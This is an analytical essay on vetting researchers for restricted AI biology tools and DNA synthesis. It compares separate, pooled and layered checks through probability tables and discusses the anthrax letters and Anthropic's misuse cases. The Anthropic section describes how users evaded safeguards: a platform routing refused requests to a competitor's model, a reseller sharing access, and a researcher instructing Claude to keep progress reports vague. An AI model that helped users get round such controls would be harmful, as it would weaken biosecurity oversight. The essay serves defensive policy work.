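Quispe could not use the FBI's scheme from Arequipa, because applicants must be physically in the United States. Even if the bureau made an exception for her, its searches would probably find very little. American and Canadian records are informative about people who have lived in those countries, but a clean result for someone who has never left Peru could simply mean that nobody in North America had reason to record anything. A global registry would need similar access to records in dozens of countries, or it would have to judge many applicants on documents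 that any provider could request. In that case, its advantage over a competent provider would be much smaller, at least for the applicants who are hardest to check.

Direct tests would be better evidence of competence than budgets are. There is a precedent in DNA screening, where a 2024 US framework only required companies to declare that they screened, and IFP reports that later tests found some of them screened badly. With each organization's consent, testers could send invented applicants to a national laboratory, a small foundation and a commercial provider, and count how many each one approved. The test should also include genuine researchers from little-known institutes, because a vetting body could catch every impostor by rejecting everyone it had not heard of.

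## The case for a shared credential under divided control

Different organizations can approve a researcher and give her access to a tool. Layered vetting already separates these jobs to some extent, since each provider adds its own check to the shared one. In its fullest version, several organizations also share the checking, so that no single organization can both approve a researcher and give her access.

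The Federal Select Agent Program already works much like this. As Feldman and colleagues point out, a scientist who has passed the FBI's check still needs her institution to give her access to the select agents it holds. A corrupt official at either the FBI or the institution would usually need an accomplice at the other.

### Three decisions inside one approval

Vetting combines three questions. If Teresa Quispe requests a tool with loosened safeguards for her hantavirus project, someone must decide whether she is who she says she is and works where she claims to, whether the project is legitimate, and whether she should have access to that tool for it.

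Her employer can answer the first question. Her institute's biosafety officer, who reviews hazardous laboratory work and has probably already approved the project, can answer the second. Only the provider knows its tool well enough to answer the third, and it has to keep answering as the tool and her use of it change. One reason Carter and Butchello give for managing access is that it creates a basis for overseeing how people use a tool.

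AI companies already keep the third decision, and some of their programs could let others help with the first. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, published on October 15, 2026, invites people to apply on behalf of an academic laboratory. OpenAI decides which laboratories are eligible. Somebody also has to decide which students and technicians belong to the laboratory, and its head can do that far more easily than OpenAI can.

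Three published designs assign the decisions differently. Feldman and colleagues rely on employers, while Chew's hackathon prototype relies on a reviewer whose decision becomes a portable credential. The third design is from SecureDNA, a free system that checks DNA orders against a database of hazardous sequences while keeping both the orders and the database secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA's exemption certificates, which let an approved laboratory order sequences that the system would otherwise block.

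| Design | Who the person is | Whether the work is legitimate | Whether to open the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | Employer | Employer | Provider |
| Chew | Issuer's reviewer | Issuer's reviewer | Provider |
| Baum and colleagues | Head of the laboratory, or the biosafety officer for a one-time exemption | Biosafety officer | DNA company for mail orders; automatic on a laboratory's own machine |

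In the first two designs, one party decides both who the person is and whether the work is legitimate. Anyone who deceives that party passes two of the three checks, and only the provider's decision remains.

### Employers that vouch for their staff

Under Feldman and colleagues' scheme, Quispe would apply through her institute rather than directly to the provider. The institute would confirm her identity, role and intended use, and check that she was not on a government exclusion list, such as the US sanctions list. A provider deciding which institutions to trust might look for a biosafety committee, a clean compliance record or government-funded research already subject to oversight.

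The provider would still screen outputs and monitor use, but Feldman and colleagues want a human to review the case before the provider cuts off anyone's access.

Here, any institution that a provider trusts can issue the credential, and its approval covers a stated use of a particular tool. The remaining weak point is the institution's own staff. Feldman and colleagues concede that someone with a real job could do legitimate work while slowly testing the system's limits, and that this would be hard to detect through monitoring.

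The penalty for careless vouching may also be hard to enforce against large institutions. An institution that repeatedly vouches for bad users can lose access for everyone who works there, but a company would hesitate to cut off a university with three thousand biologists because two of them had lied. It would lose little by dropping a small institute, so the threat would probably affect places like Quispe's most.

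If a provider had never heard of her institute, a better-known university could sponsor her and take responsibility for what she did. Feldman and colleagues treat an institution's refusal to sponsor somebody as a further sign of risk, but that seems hasty, because the university may not know her.

This is still a proposal. Providers could adopt it through their terms of service, without any new law, but Feldman and colleagues have not tried it on real applicants.

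### One review, several sets of rules

Chew's prototype ties each credential to the researcher's own device, so that a thief who copied the credential could not use it. The reviewer can approve four kinds of activity:

- using restricted AI tools for biology
- placing low-risk DNA orders
- running a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory
- asking for an exemption to order a hazardous sequence, which always goes to a human reviewer

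The reviewer can also grant some of these and withhold others. An applicant with an unusual background might get access to the AI tools but not the synthesizer, whereas a stricter system would have rejected her.

A provider's software first verifies the credential and then applies the provider's own rules. In one test, a synthesis company received a valid credential but sent the order to a human because the sequence screening results were missing. In another, an AI company refused a request that should have gone to a DNA company. All 22 tests of this kind produced the intended result. They show that software can apply such rules consistently, but Chew does not claim that reviewers would classify real applicants correctly.

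The prototype separates approving from unlocking, but it assumes a single trusted issuer, so all the approving still happens in one place. Only the providers' own rules could still stop someone with a forged credential. Chew leaves open who may issue credentials, on what authority, and what should happen when an intruder compromises an issuer. The prototype's signing key is in its public code, which is harmless in a demonstration but shows how far the project is from real use.

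Letting each provider apply its own rules also leaves the differences between them in place. NIST, the US standards agency, tracked twelve test orders for DNA containing viral sequences and found that the ordering process differed between providers. Three orders went through without follow-up. Some of those providers may have screened the sequences and judged them safe, so these orders were not necessarily screening failures. But an impostor with a shared credential could look for the provider that asks the fewest questions.

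### Certificates for named sequences

Some DNA companies contact a customer's biosafety authority before they fill an order for hazardous DNA. SecureDNA in effect replaces that step with a signature. Its Swiss foundation certifies national biosafety authorities, which certify local biosafety officers. The officers certify laboratory heads, who certify the people working for them.

The officer signs a list of organisms or sequences that the laboratory may order. In an example from Baum and colleagues, a laboratory developing a poultry vaccine gets approval for ordinary influenza sequences and for highly pathogenic avian influenza. The laboratory would need a separate exemption for the 1918 pandemic strain.

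To use the exemption, a researcher confirms her identity with a hardware key that costs $20 to $30, or with a one-time code. Companies ship DNA ordered under the exemption only to the laboratory's registered address. The system also notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact, so an unexpected order should attract attention.

Control is least divided where the process is most automatic. SecureDNA's answer is only advice for mail orders, which the synthesis company can still refuse, but it is final on a benchtop synthesizer. Automatic approval spares legitimate researchers a delay, as SecureDNA says, but it also means that nobody takes a fresh look before the machine starts.

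SecureDNA, which its foundation launched in late 2022, is the most mature of the three. An outside security review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), calls the foundation the "singular root of trust". The foundation creates the root certificates on which all the others depend, handles requests for exemption certificates and releases the software.

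The designers worked hard to avoid this kind of concentration elsewhere. They split the secret screening key among several servers, so that an intruder in one server could not recover it and the loss of one server would not stop screening. But the exemptions still depend on one foundation, which also builds its root certificates into the software that DNA companies run. If a root certificate were compromised, the foundation would have to issue new software to every company to replace it.

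### What the extra parties cost

Under divided control, Quispe has to wait for more people. Suppose her institute takes five days to confirm her identity, a national authority then takes ten days to review her project, and four providers then take three days, working at the same time, to apply their own rules. She would have all four services after 18 days. If the providers had each vetted her separately and at the same time, taking 12 days, she would have finished six days earlier but filled in more forms. With the shared credential, however, adding a fifth service later would take three days instead of 12. These figures are invented, but the pattern would hold wherever the shared checks are slow.

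Few people ordering DNA would face that wait. Baum and colleagues estimate that SecureDNA would initially block fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. Their software can also turn a laboratory's approved registration document into a list of exemptions, reusing the biosafety officer's earlier decision. AI companies would probably have many more applicants, because their classifiers can interrupt ordinary professional questions, and fewer of those applicants would have a document covering what they want to ask.

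More parties also means more connections to secure, and more places where a flaw can go unnoticed. Cryptographers had published proofs for the mathematics behind SecureDNA, but Sherman and colleagues found a flaw in how its parts identified themselves to one another. A procedure meant to verify both sides of a connection verified only one, so the servers could not be sure who was contacting them. This weakened the limits that protect the secret list of hazards. Sherman and colleagues judged the risk low, and version 1.1.0 fixed the flaw.

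### The weakest issuer

The main objection is that a provider accepting credentials from many issuers is only as safe as the worst of them. Suppose 19 of 20 issuers would each mistakenly approve one impostor in 100, and the last would approve one in four. If impostors chose issuers at random, about 2 in 100 would get through. But an impostor who knows which issuer is careless can apply there and have a one-in-four chance, however careful the other 19 are.

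Someone who wants to forge credentials has a similar advantage, because any one of the 20 signing keys would be enough. A single well-run registry is better on this point, since it has only one key to guard.

Competition among issuers could make this worse. Baum and colleagues note that biosafety review is available as a commercial service, so researchers anywhere could use SecureDNA's exemptions. That would help Quispe if her institute had no biosafety officer. But a company that depends on applicants' fees has a reason to be lenient with them.

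The usual reply is to limit what each issuer may attest, and for whom. Quispe's institute could vouch only for its own staff, and providers' software would reject a credential the institute signed for someone at a university in Brazil. SecureDNA already enforces a limit of this kind, since someone with an exemption can pass on all or part of it to another person but cannot add a sequence to it. If the officer in Arequipa could approve only hantaviruses, someone who bribed her still could not get approval for smallpox.

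These limits contain the damage a bad issuer can do, but they don't prevent it. The same officer could still invent an employee and approve him for hantaviruses. A public log of credentials might let the institute spot a name it doesn't recognise, and providers could require a second approver for the most dangerous tools.

Limits on subject matter also work much better for DNA than for AI. A synthesis company can compare an order with a list of permitted sequences. Chew's prototype has one broad approval for AI tools, which does not distinguish hantavirus researchers from influenza researchers. An issuer could add "hantaviruses only" to the credential, but the AI company would then need a classifier to decide which questions qualified, and much of a model's output about one virus may apply to others. For AI access, restricting whom an issuer can vouch for is likely to help more than restricting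 the subject.

Someone also has to set the limits. In SecureDNA, the foundation starts with that power and passes it to national authorities, so a government that controlled its country's authority could certify any officers it liked. In Feldman and colleagues' scheme, each provider chooses which institutions to trust, so there is no central body to corrupt. But every provider would have to judge thousands of institutions, and the university group that had never heard of Quispe's institute would probably still turn her away.

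A compromise would be a shared list of issuers, with each provider free to reject any it distrusts. If one issuer were breached, a provider could stop accepting its credentials and lock out only the researchers whom that issuer had approved. With a single central registry, the provider would have to lock out everyone or go back to vetting researchers itself.

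## How far one mistaken approval reaches

A mistaken approval gives an impostor access to more providers when they share a registry. But separate vetting gives him more chances to be approved, because he can try another provider whenever one refuses him. We can compare the two effects using invented numbers.

### Five providers and a 2 percent chance

Suppose five providers restrict their tools, and a malicious applicant has a 2 percent chance of passing each provider's check. Suppose also that the checks fail independently, so an applicant who fools one reviewer is no more likely to fool the next. In practice, the same forged letter might work on several of them.

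If five providers vet an unsuitable applicant separately, each has a 98 percent chance of refusing him. The chance that all five refuse him is 0.98^5, or about 90.4 percent, so the chance that at least one lets him in is about 9.6 percent. If they pool their vetting, his chance of passing is only 2 percent, but passing gets him into all five.

Suppose each vetting decision has a 2% chance of wrongly approving an applicant who should be rejected. Of five providers, an average of 0.1 admit him whether they vet separately (5 × 0.02) or rely on one pooled decision (0.02 × 5). Pooling makes it less likely that he gets in anywhere, but a single mistaken approval admits him to all five. With separate vetting, the chance that all five admit him is 0.02^5, or about 1 in 300 million, if their decisions are independent.

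Under layered vetting, he has to pass the shared check and then at least one provider's own check. If he has a 2 percent chance at each of those too, his overall chance is 0.02 × 0.096, or about 0.19 percent. For 1,000 malicious applicants, the averages would be:

| Design | Get into at least one provider | Get into all five | Total approvals by providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 96 | Almost none | 100 |
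| Pooled | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Layered | 2 | Almost none | 2 |

Layered vetting does so well here because every provider repeats a full check. If each provider instead stopped only half of the impostors who arrived with a valid credential, an impostor with one would have a 1 − 0.5^5, or 97 percent, chance of getting past at least one of the five. His overall chance of getting access would fall only from 2 percent to 1.94 percent. Weak extra checks barely reduce the risk when an impostor can try all five providers and needs only one to accept him. They would also be the only checks left if he had a forged credential.

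The 2 percent is a guess, and no AI provider appears to have published a real figure. The comparison changes little as long as the rate is low. At 0.2 percent, an impostor would still be almost five times as likely to get in somewhere under separate vetting as under pooled vetting. Pooling helps less against a stronger attacker. Someone with a government's help and a 50 percent chance of passing each check would get in somewhere 97 percent of the time with separate vetting and 50 percent with pooled vetting.

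The pooled figure also holds only if he applies once. If he could return to the registry under four new names, with a 2 percent chance each time, his overall chance would be back to 9.6 percent, and one approval would still get him into all five providers. Much of the benefit of pooling therefore depends on recognizing applicants who return under new names.

### When one tool is enough

With pooled vetting, the impostor has to pass only one shared check, whether he needs one tool or all five. Pooling is therefore at least as safe as separate vetting if his chance of passing that check is no higher than his chance of getting the same tools from separate providers.

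If a malicious applicant needs only one tool to do the harm he plans, the shared check can approve him up to 9.6 percent of the time, almost five times the error rate of each separate check, and still be no worse than the separate checks combined. If harm instead grows in proportion to the number of providers he gets into, the average number matters, so the shared check must be at least as accurate as each separate one.

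The comparison changes much more if he needs other things. The table shows his chance of getting everything he needs, again assuming a 2 percent chance of mistaken approval at each check.

| What he needs | Separate | Pooled | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five tools | 9.6% | 2% | 0.19% |
| One particular tool | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Any one of four AI models, plus DNA from the fifth provider | 0.16% | 2% | 0.003% |
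| Two particular tools | 0.04% | 2% | 0.0008% |
| All five tools | About 1 in 300 million | 2% | Practically zero |

If an applicant who should be refused needs an AI model and a DNA company, the shared check has to be about 13 times as accurate as each separate check to be equally safe. If the applicant needs two particular tools, the shared check has to be 50 times as accurate.

Chatbots seem to be fairly close substitutes for one another, but they refuse different things, and Marshall and colleagues warn that someone could exploit those differences by questioning several models. Suppose an impostor could do 9 percent more harm with all five providers than with one (another invented figure). The shared check could then wrongly approve him up to about 8.8 percent of the time before pooling became the worse choice.

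Tools of different kinds are more likely to be useful together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, discusses the use of specialized biology tools by AI agents, which can plan work and operate other software. The combination may create greater risks than either does alone, so an impostor might want approval for both.

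The same brief also gives a reason he might not need both approvals. Many biology tools are open to anyone, and agents may increasingly be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software. Access to one strong AI model could then make up for a refusal from the group that runs the design tool. The brief calls its findings preliminary and doesn't measure how close agents come to doing this.

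An agent still needs a machine or a company that makes DNA to turn a file into physical DNA. The Frontier Model Forum names DNA order screening as one of the chokepoints that could stop misuse further along. This makes the table's third row the most realistic of the five, at least for someone who needs made-to-order DNA.

That row also suggests a compromise. If the four AI companies shared one check and the DNA company ran its own full check, the impostor's chance of passing both would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. That is a quarter of the risk under five separate checks and a fiftieth of the risk under a single shared check. Sharing a check works best among providers whose tools are interchangeable, with a separate check wherever an attacker needs a second kind of tool. DNA companies are interchangeable too, so they could share their own registry.

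The reach of a mistaken approval also depends on how much it unlocks. Marshall and colleagues divide the prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the public into two groups. The first contains 149 prompts about dual-use research, which a model could answer for verified scientists. The second contains 249 prompts on a narrower range of topics with the highest risk, and access to those answers would require additional, in-depth vetting, even for people who work in biosecurity. If the shared credential unlocked only the first group, an impostor who held it at all five providers would still not get the most dangerous answers.

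### Researchers turned away by mistake

The same calculation applies to mistaken refusals. Suppose each check wrongly refuses 10 percent of legitimate researchers, again independently. Pooled vetting would deny one in ten of them access to all five providers. With separate vetting, the chance that all five refuse the same legitimate researcher is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000.

Separate vetting is clearly better for a researcher who can manage with any one of the tools. It is worse for someone who needs all five, because all five providers would accept her only 59 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent under pooled vetting. Teresa Quispe, who needs four services for her hantavirus project, would have a 66 percent chance of getting all four with separate vetting and a 90 percent chance with pooled vetting. Pooling helps both honest researchers and impostors most when they need several tools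 together.

Legitimate researchers fare worst under layered vetting. The registry would turn away one in ten of them, and each provider would then turn away a tenth of the rest. Any given provider would therefore be closed to 19 percent of them, and only 53 percent would get into all five. Providers could reduce these losses by asking only about matters the registry had not already settled.

The pooled check would also refuse far more legitimate researchers than impostors. If one of 10,000 applicants were an impostor, the check would have a 98 percent chance of stopping that person but would also turn away about 1,000 legitimate researchers. A more lenient registry would turn away fewer people but would presumably let more impostors through.

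An appeals process could approve some of the researchers who were refused by mistake, and it would be easier to run at a registry. Among the same 10,000 people, a registry would have 1,000 mistaken refusals to reconsider, while separate vetting would produce about 5,000, spread across different providers. But impostors can appeal too, and any appeal that ignores the reasons for the first refusal gives them another chance to be approved.

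### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

According to the US government, at least one vetted scientist has used his access to kill people. In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several media organizations, killing five people and sickening 17 others. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), which followed a seven-year investigation led by the FBI, concluded that Bruce Ivins had mailed the letters and acted alone. Ivins was an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case.

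Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained, then tried to rule out everyone else with access to it. They found that just before each mailing he had been alone in the laboratory late at night, which was unusual for him, and he could not give a good reason for it. They also pointed to his rare skill at preparing spores, his fear that the Army would end his vaccine program, and his history of mailing packages under false names.

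The scientific part of this case is weaker than the Justice Department made it sound. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI requested, found that the genetic results were consistent with the spores coming from Ivins's flask but did not prove it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently, and investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility. The review also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill or time it took to prepare the spores. The work might have taken two days or several months, so his expertise and late nights are somewhat weaker evidence against him. The review covered only the laboratory work and took no position on his guilt.

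If the Justice Department was right, part of the failure was ordinary carelessness. Ivins had named his psychiatrist on disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, CBS News reported. A federal judge later authorized a panel, mostly psychiatrists, to study his medical records, and it concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance when he started at the laboratory in 1980. The panel was not fully independent of the investigation. Its chairman was a longtime FBI consultant, and the bureau supplied the case files and paid the members' expenses, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*.

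The Army gave Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, almost three years after the letters, CBS News reported. By then the FBI had spent much of its effort on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory, had access to the same strain of anthrax, and filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic used to treat it. The investigators' interest in him became widely known in August 2002, but they later excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms where Ivins's flask was stored. A shared registry that acted on the government's suspicions in 2003 would probably have cut Hatfill off from every provider and left Ivins approved.

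A check that included reading the psychiatrist's file might have stopped Ivins, but it would still have been a judgment about his record. Many people with a history of mental illness never hurt anyone, and a rule that excluded them all would add to the mistaken refusals. No member of the panel believed that there is such a thing as a bioterrorist profile, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). The chairman said that people very close to Ivins believed he was innocent, which he attributed to Ivins's success in hiding his obsessions. If the chairman was right, even a reference from a colleague of many years may reveal little about intent.

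One approval was enough in this case because the laboratory held both the anthrax and the equipment to process it. Ivins would have gained little from access to four more laboratories. That fits the top row of the table, where a single accurate check is more valuable than limits on how many laboratories an approval covers. But one case can't show how often vetting fails.

Ivins also worked at the laboratory for two decades before the letters. *Fed panel wants more scrutiny of biolab workers* (Dishneau, 2010) reported that after the investigation, a federal working group recommended screening such researchers more often, with random drug tests and closer monitoring of their mental and physical health. A registry that never repeated its checks would have the same weakness, and every provider would keep accepting a mistaken approval until somebody happened to question it.

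### The scientists Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released on September 10, 2026, provides the closest evidence from AI. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. None of the scientists had gone through one of Anthropic's access programs. They had evaded the company's ban on users in certain countries, so these were not mistaken approvals. The cases still show what a reviewer would have had to judge.

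In the first case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape immunity. The application suggested the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In the second, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which helped mostly with clerical work.

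The classifiers did not block the third project, which sought to weaken a virus from the smallpox family. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application in about an hour. The last two projects involved venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims, and also went ahead largely unimpeded. In one, the researcher told Claude to describe a toxin and viral proteins only vaguely in progress reports.

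Each project had a plausible peaceful purpose, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence as saying that the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya work "was meant to be weaponised." Andrew Weber, a former US defense official who reviewed the report before its release, was much more certain, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. If the company that investigated the accounts and an experienced outside reviewer can differ this much about intent, a vetting reviewer working from an application form will often have to guess.

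Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, saying that identifying them could expose them to harm. One critic on X, quoted by The National (2026), complained that the company makes claims nobody can verify. Anthropic concludes that only programs for trusted users can offer advanced biology safely, and it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells access to these models and is setting up its own vetting program.

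The cases show that a classifier often can't tell a vaccine project from a weapons project by reading the request, but they don't show that vetting can. A check of identity and professional record would have found working scientists, some with state funding and at least one in a credible institution. A registry could have refused them because of their country or their links to a military institute, but that test is crude. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

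Asking applicants about their intentions would not always reveal a dangerous project, even if they answered honestly. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. It employed thousands of researchers, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A reviewer who interviewed one of them would have heard a sincere account of a peaceful project.

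The first case also shows how an attacker can switch providers. Anthropic's investigation of the chikungunya request found that such a request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. If another company's model will answer, a refusal only inconveniences users like these, so a strict check at Anthropic protects little unless its competitors are about as strict.

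The account in the smallpox-family case belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The arithmetic above assumes that each approval admits one person. If a registry approved someone who then resold access to as many customers, more than a dozen unchecked people could use every provider that accepted the reseller's credential.

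## Whether separate checks fail independently

The calculation for five providers assumed that an impostor who fools one reviewer is no more likely than any other impostor to fool the next. This assumption is doubtful if the reviewers look at the same evidence. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more safeguards fail for the same reason. Where that can happen, a second safeguard adds less protection than it seems to.

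No AI provider appears to have published data on how often its checks and a competitor's fail on the same applicant. The best evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers argued over a very similar question in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Some designers of aircraft and railway systems tried to guard against programming errors by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two such programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Layered vetting works in much the same way, admitting an applicant only if he passes both checks.

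The second program helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson had students write 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar signals and decide whether to launch an interceptor, using 15 conditions that mostly concerned geometry. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different 200, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

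They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, that would have happened about 126 times. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

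Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

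The shared faults turned up in programs from both universities, so a bad lecture at one of them can't explain the overlap. Experience didn't prevent it either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately still make mistakes in the same places. They limited their conclusion to this one problem, and the programs were short.

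The result annoyed supporters of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that a class assignment was a poor test of it. Their own study produced six programs in six languages, and they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

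Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. Some faults in their own experiment had looked unrelated but still caused joint failures. They could find no statistical test of independence in the Los Angeles study. They also thought that its 64-page specification dictated so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

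This is one side's account of a bad-tempered dispute, but it has fairly strong support. According to Knight and Leveson, a group led by NASA's Dave Eckhardt collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities and reached the same conclusion. John Kelly, one of the critics, was in that group. He and Knight both co-wrote the 1991 paper *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* with Eckhardt, Caglayan and others.

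Taking the majority output of three of the original 27 programs still cut the average failure rate from 0.07 percent to 0.004 percent. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to roughly 0.0001 percent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) counts this as a real benefit, although some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs. The experiment makes it reasonable to expect a second vetting check to help, but by much less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest.

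### When some applicants are harder for everyone

In a 1985 NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how this could happen without any contact between the programmers. They gave each case a difficulty, the share of all the programs people might write that would get that case wrong. In vetting, a malicious applicant's difficulty, θ, is the chance that a randomly chosen check would approve him.

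If two providers check this applicant separately, the chance that both approve him is θ × θ. The joint failure rate for all malicious applicants is therefore the average of θ². The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how widely the values are spread:

joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two checks of the same kind failed independently, they would both fail at a rate equal to the square of their average failure rate. The actual rate is that square plus the variance in the chance of failure from case to case. A variance can't be negative, so the checks fail together at least as often as independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two rates are equal only if every case is equally hard.

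Suppose 10 percent of malicious applicants are skilled impostors who pass any check 20 percent of the time, and the rest never pass. Each check still fails 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent, of the time, as in the original calculation. Two checks both fail 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4 percent, of the time, compared with 0.04 percent if they failed independently. In the formula, the squared mean contributes 0.0004 and the variance contributes 0.0036, so differences between applicants account for nine-tenths of the joint failures.

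In this example, an impostor who has passed one check must be skilled, so his chance of passing the next is 20 percent instead of 2 percent, even though nobody copies anyone else's decision.

### The five providers again

With these skilled impostors, the chance that a malicious applicant gets everything he needs becomes:

| What he needs | Separate | Pooled | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five tools | 6.7% | 2% | 1.34% |
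| One particular tool | 2% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Any one of four AI models, plus DNA from the fifth provider | 1.2% | 2% | 0.24% |
| Two particular tools | 0.4% | 2% | 0.08% |
| All five tools | 0.003% | 2% | 0.0006% |

In the top row, correlation helps separate vetting. A skilled impostor has a 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent, chance of getting past at least one of five checks. Skilled impostors are one in ten malicious applicants, so the failure rate is 6.7 percent, compared with 9.6 percent if the checks failed independently. In both cases the providers make 100 mistaken approvals for every 1,000 malicious applicants, but with correlation those approvals go to about 67 people instead of 96. The extra approvals don't help an impostor who needs only one tool.

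Correlation hurts layered vetting because an impostor gets in only when the shared check and a provider's check both fail, and the two now fail on the same people much more often. The failure rate in the top row is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.67, or 1.34 percent, about seven times the original 0.19 percent. Layered vetting is still the safest of the three designs, but its failure rate has risen from about a tenth of pooling's to about two-thirds.

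Separate vetting also loses much of its advantage when an impostor needs several tools. If he needs an AI model and a DNA company, the shared check now has to be only about 1.7 times as accurate as each separate check to be equally safe, down from 13. The compromise, where four AI companies share a check and the DNA company runs its own, would let 0.4 percent through, which is still only a third of the risk under five separate checks.

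These results depend on how unequal the impostors are. Each row below has the same 2 percent error rate for a single check, and therefore for pooled vetting:

| Malicious applicants | Two checks both fail | Separate: at least one of five fails | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass 2% of the time | 0.04% | 9.6% | 0.19% |
| 10% pass 20% of the time, the rest never | 0.4% | 6.7% | 1.34% |
| 4% pass half the time, the rest never | 1% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
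| 2% always pass, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the bottom row, every check makes exactly the same mistakes, so the choice of design doesn't affect whether an impostor gets in somewhere. Under every design, an impostor who gets into one provider gets into all five.

A provider can't tell from its own error rate which row it is in. Testers would have to send the same invented applicants to two providers and count how many passed both. With 1,000 such applicants, they would expect fewer than one joint approval in the first row and about four in the second, and few providers would agree to a test that large. A smaller test with only skilled impostors would be more informative. The problem is harder for aircraft software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence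 at the extreme reliability such software needs.

Mistaken refusals can be correlated too. Suppose one legitimate researcher in five works at an institution that reviewers don't recognise, and each check refuses half of these researchers and no other legitimate ones. Each check still turns away 10 percent of legitimate researchers, but the chance that all five providers refuse the same person is one in 160, compared with one in 100,000 if refusals were independent. Teresa Quispe, whose institute few reviewers know, would have a 6 percent chance of getting all four services she needs under separate vetting, and a 50 percent chance under pooled vetting. Trying another provider helps much less if every reviewer is suspicious of her for the same reason.

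### What providers already share

Companies' vetting checks may be less independent than they look, because companies buy parts of them from the same suppliers. Anthropic's *Identity verification* names Persona Identities as the company's verification partner for "a few use cases". OpenAI has also used Persona, including to let ChatGPT users confirm their age.

It isn't clear that either company uses Persona for biology access. If both did, a false document that Persona failed to detect could work at both. They might set different rules for borderline cases or have their own staff look again, which would reduce the overlap. Persona would also check only the applicant's identity, so each company would still have to judge the project.

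Other overlaps come from the evidence itself:

- **Institutional email.** If a university gives an account to the wrong person, or fails to close one after someone leaves, every provider that relies on the address is wrong about the same person.
- **Publication records.** Reviewers at different companies search the same papers. A real scientist with bad intentions has a convincing record everywhere, and an honest newcomer has a thin one everywhere.
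- **Sanctions lists.** Someone who isn't on a government list passes that check at every provider. Searching the same list five times adds almost nothing, except where a provider catches a spelling of a name that the others missed.

Automated review could add another overlap between providers' checks. IFP reported that it costs little, which gives providers a strong reason to adopt it. If several used the same model with similar instructions, they would probably make many of the same mistakes, even if their human reviewers had never made the same mistakes as each other.

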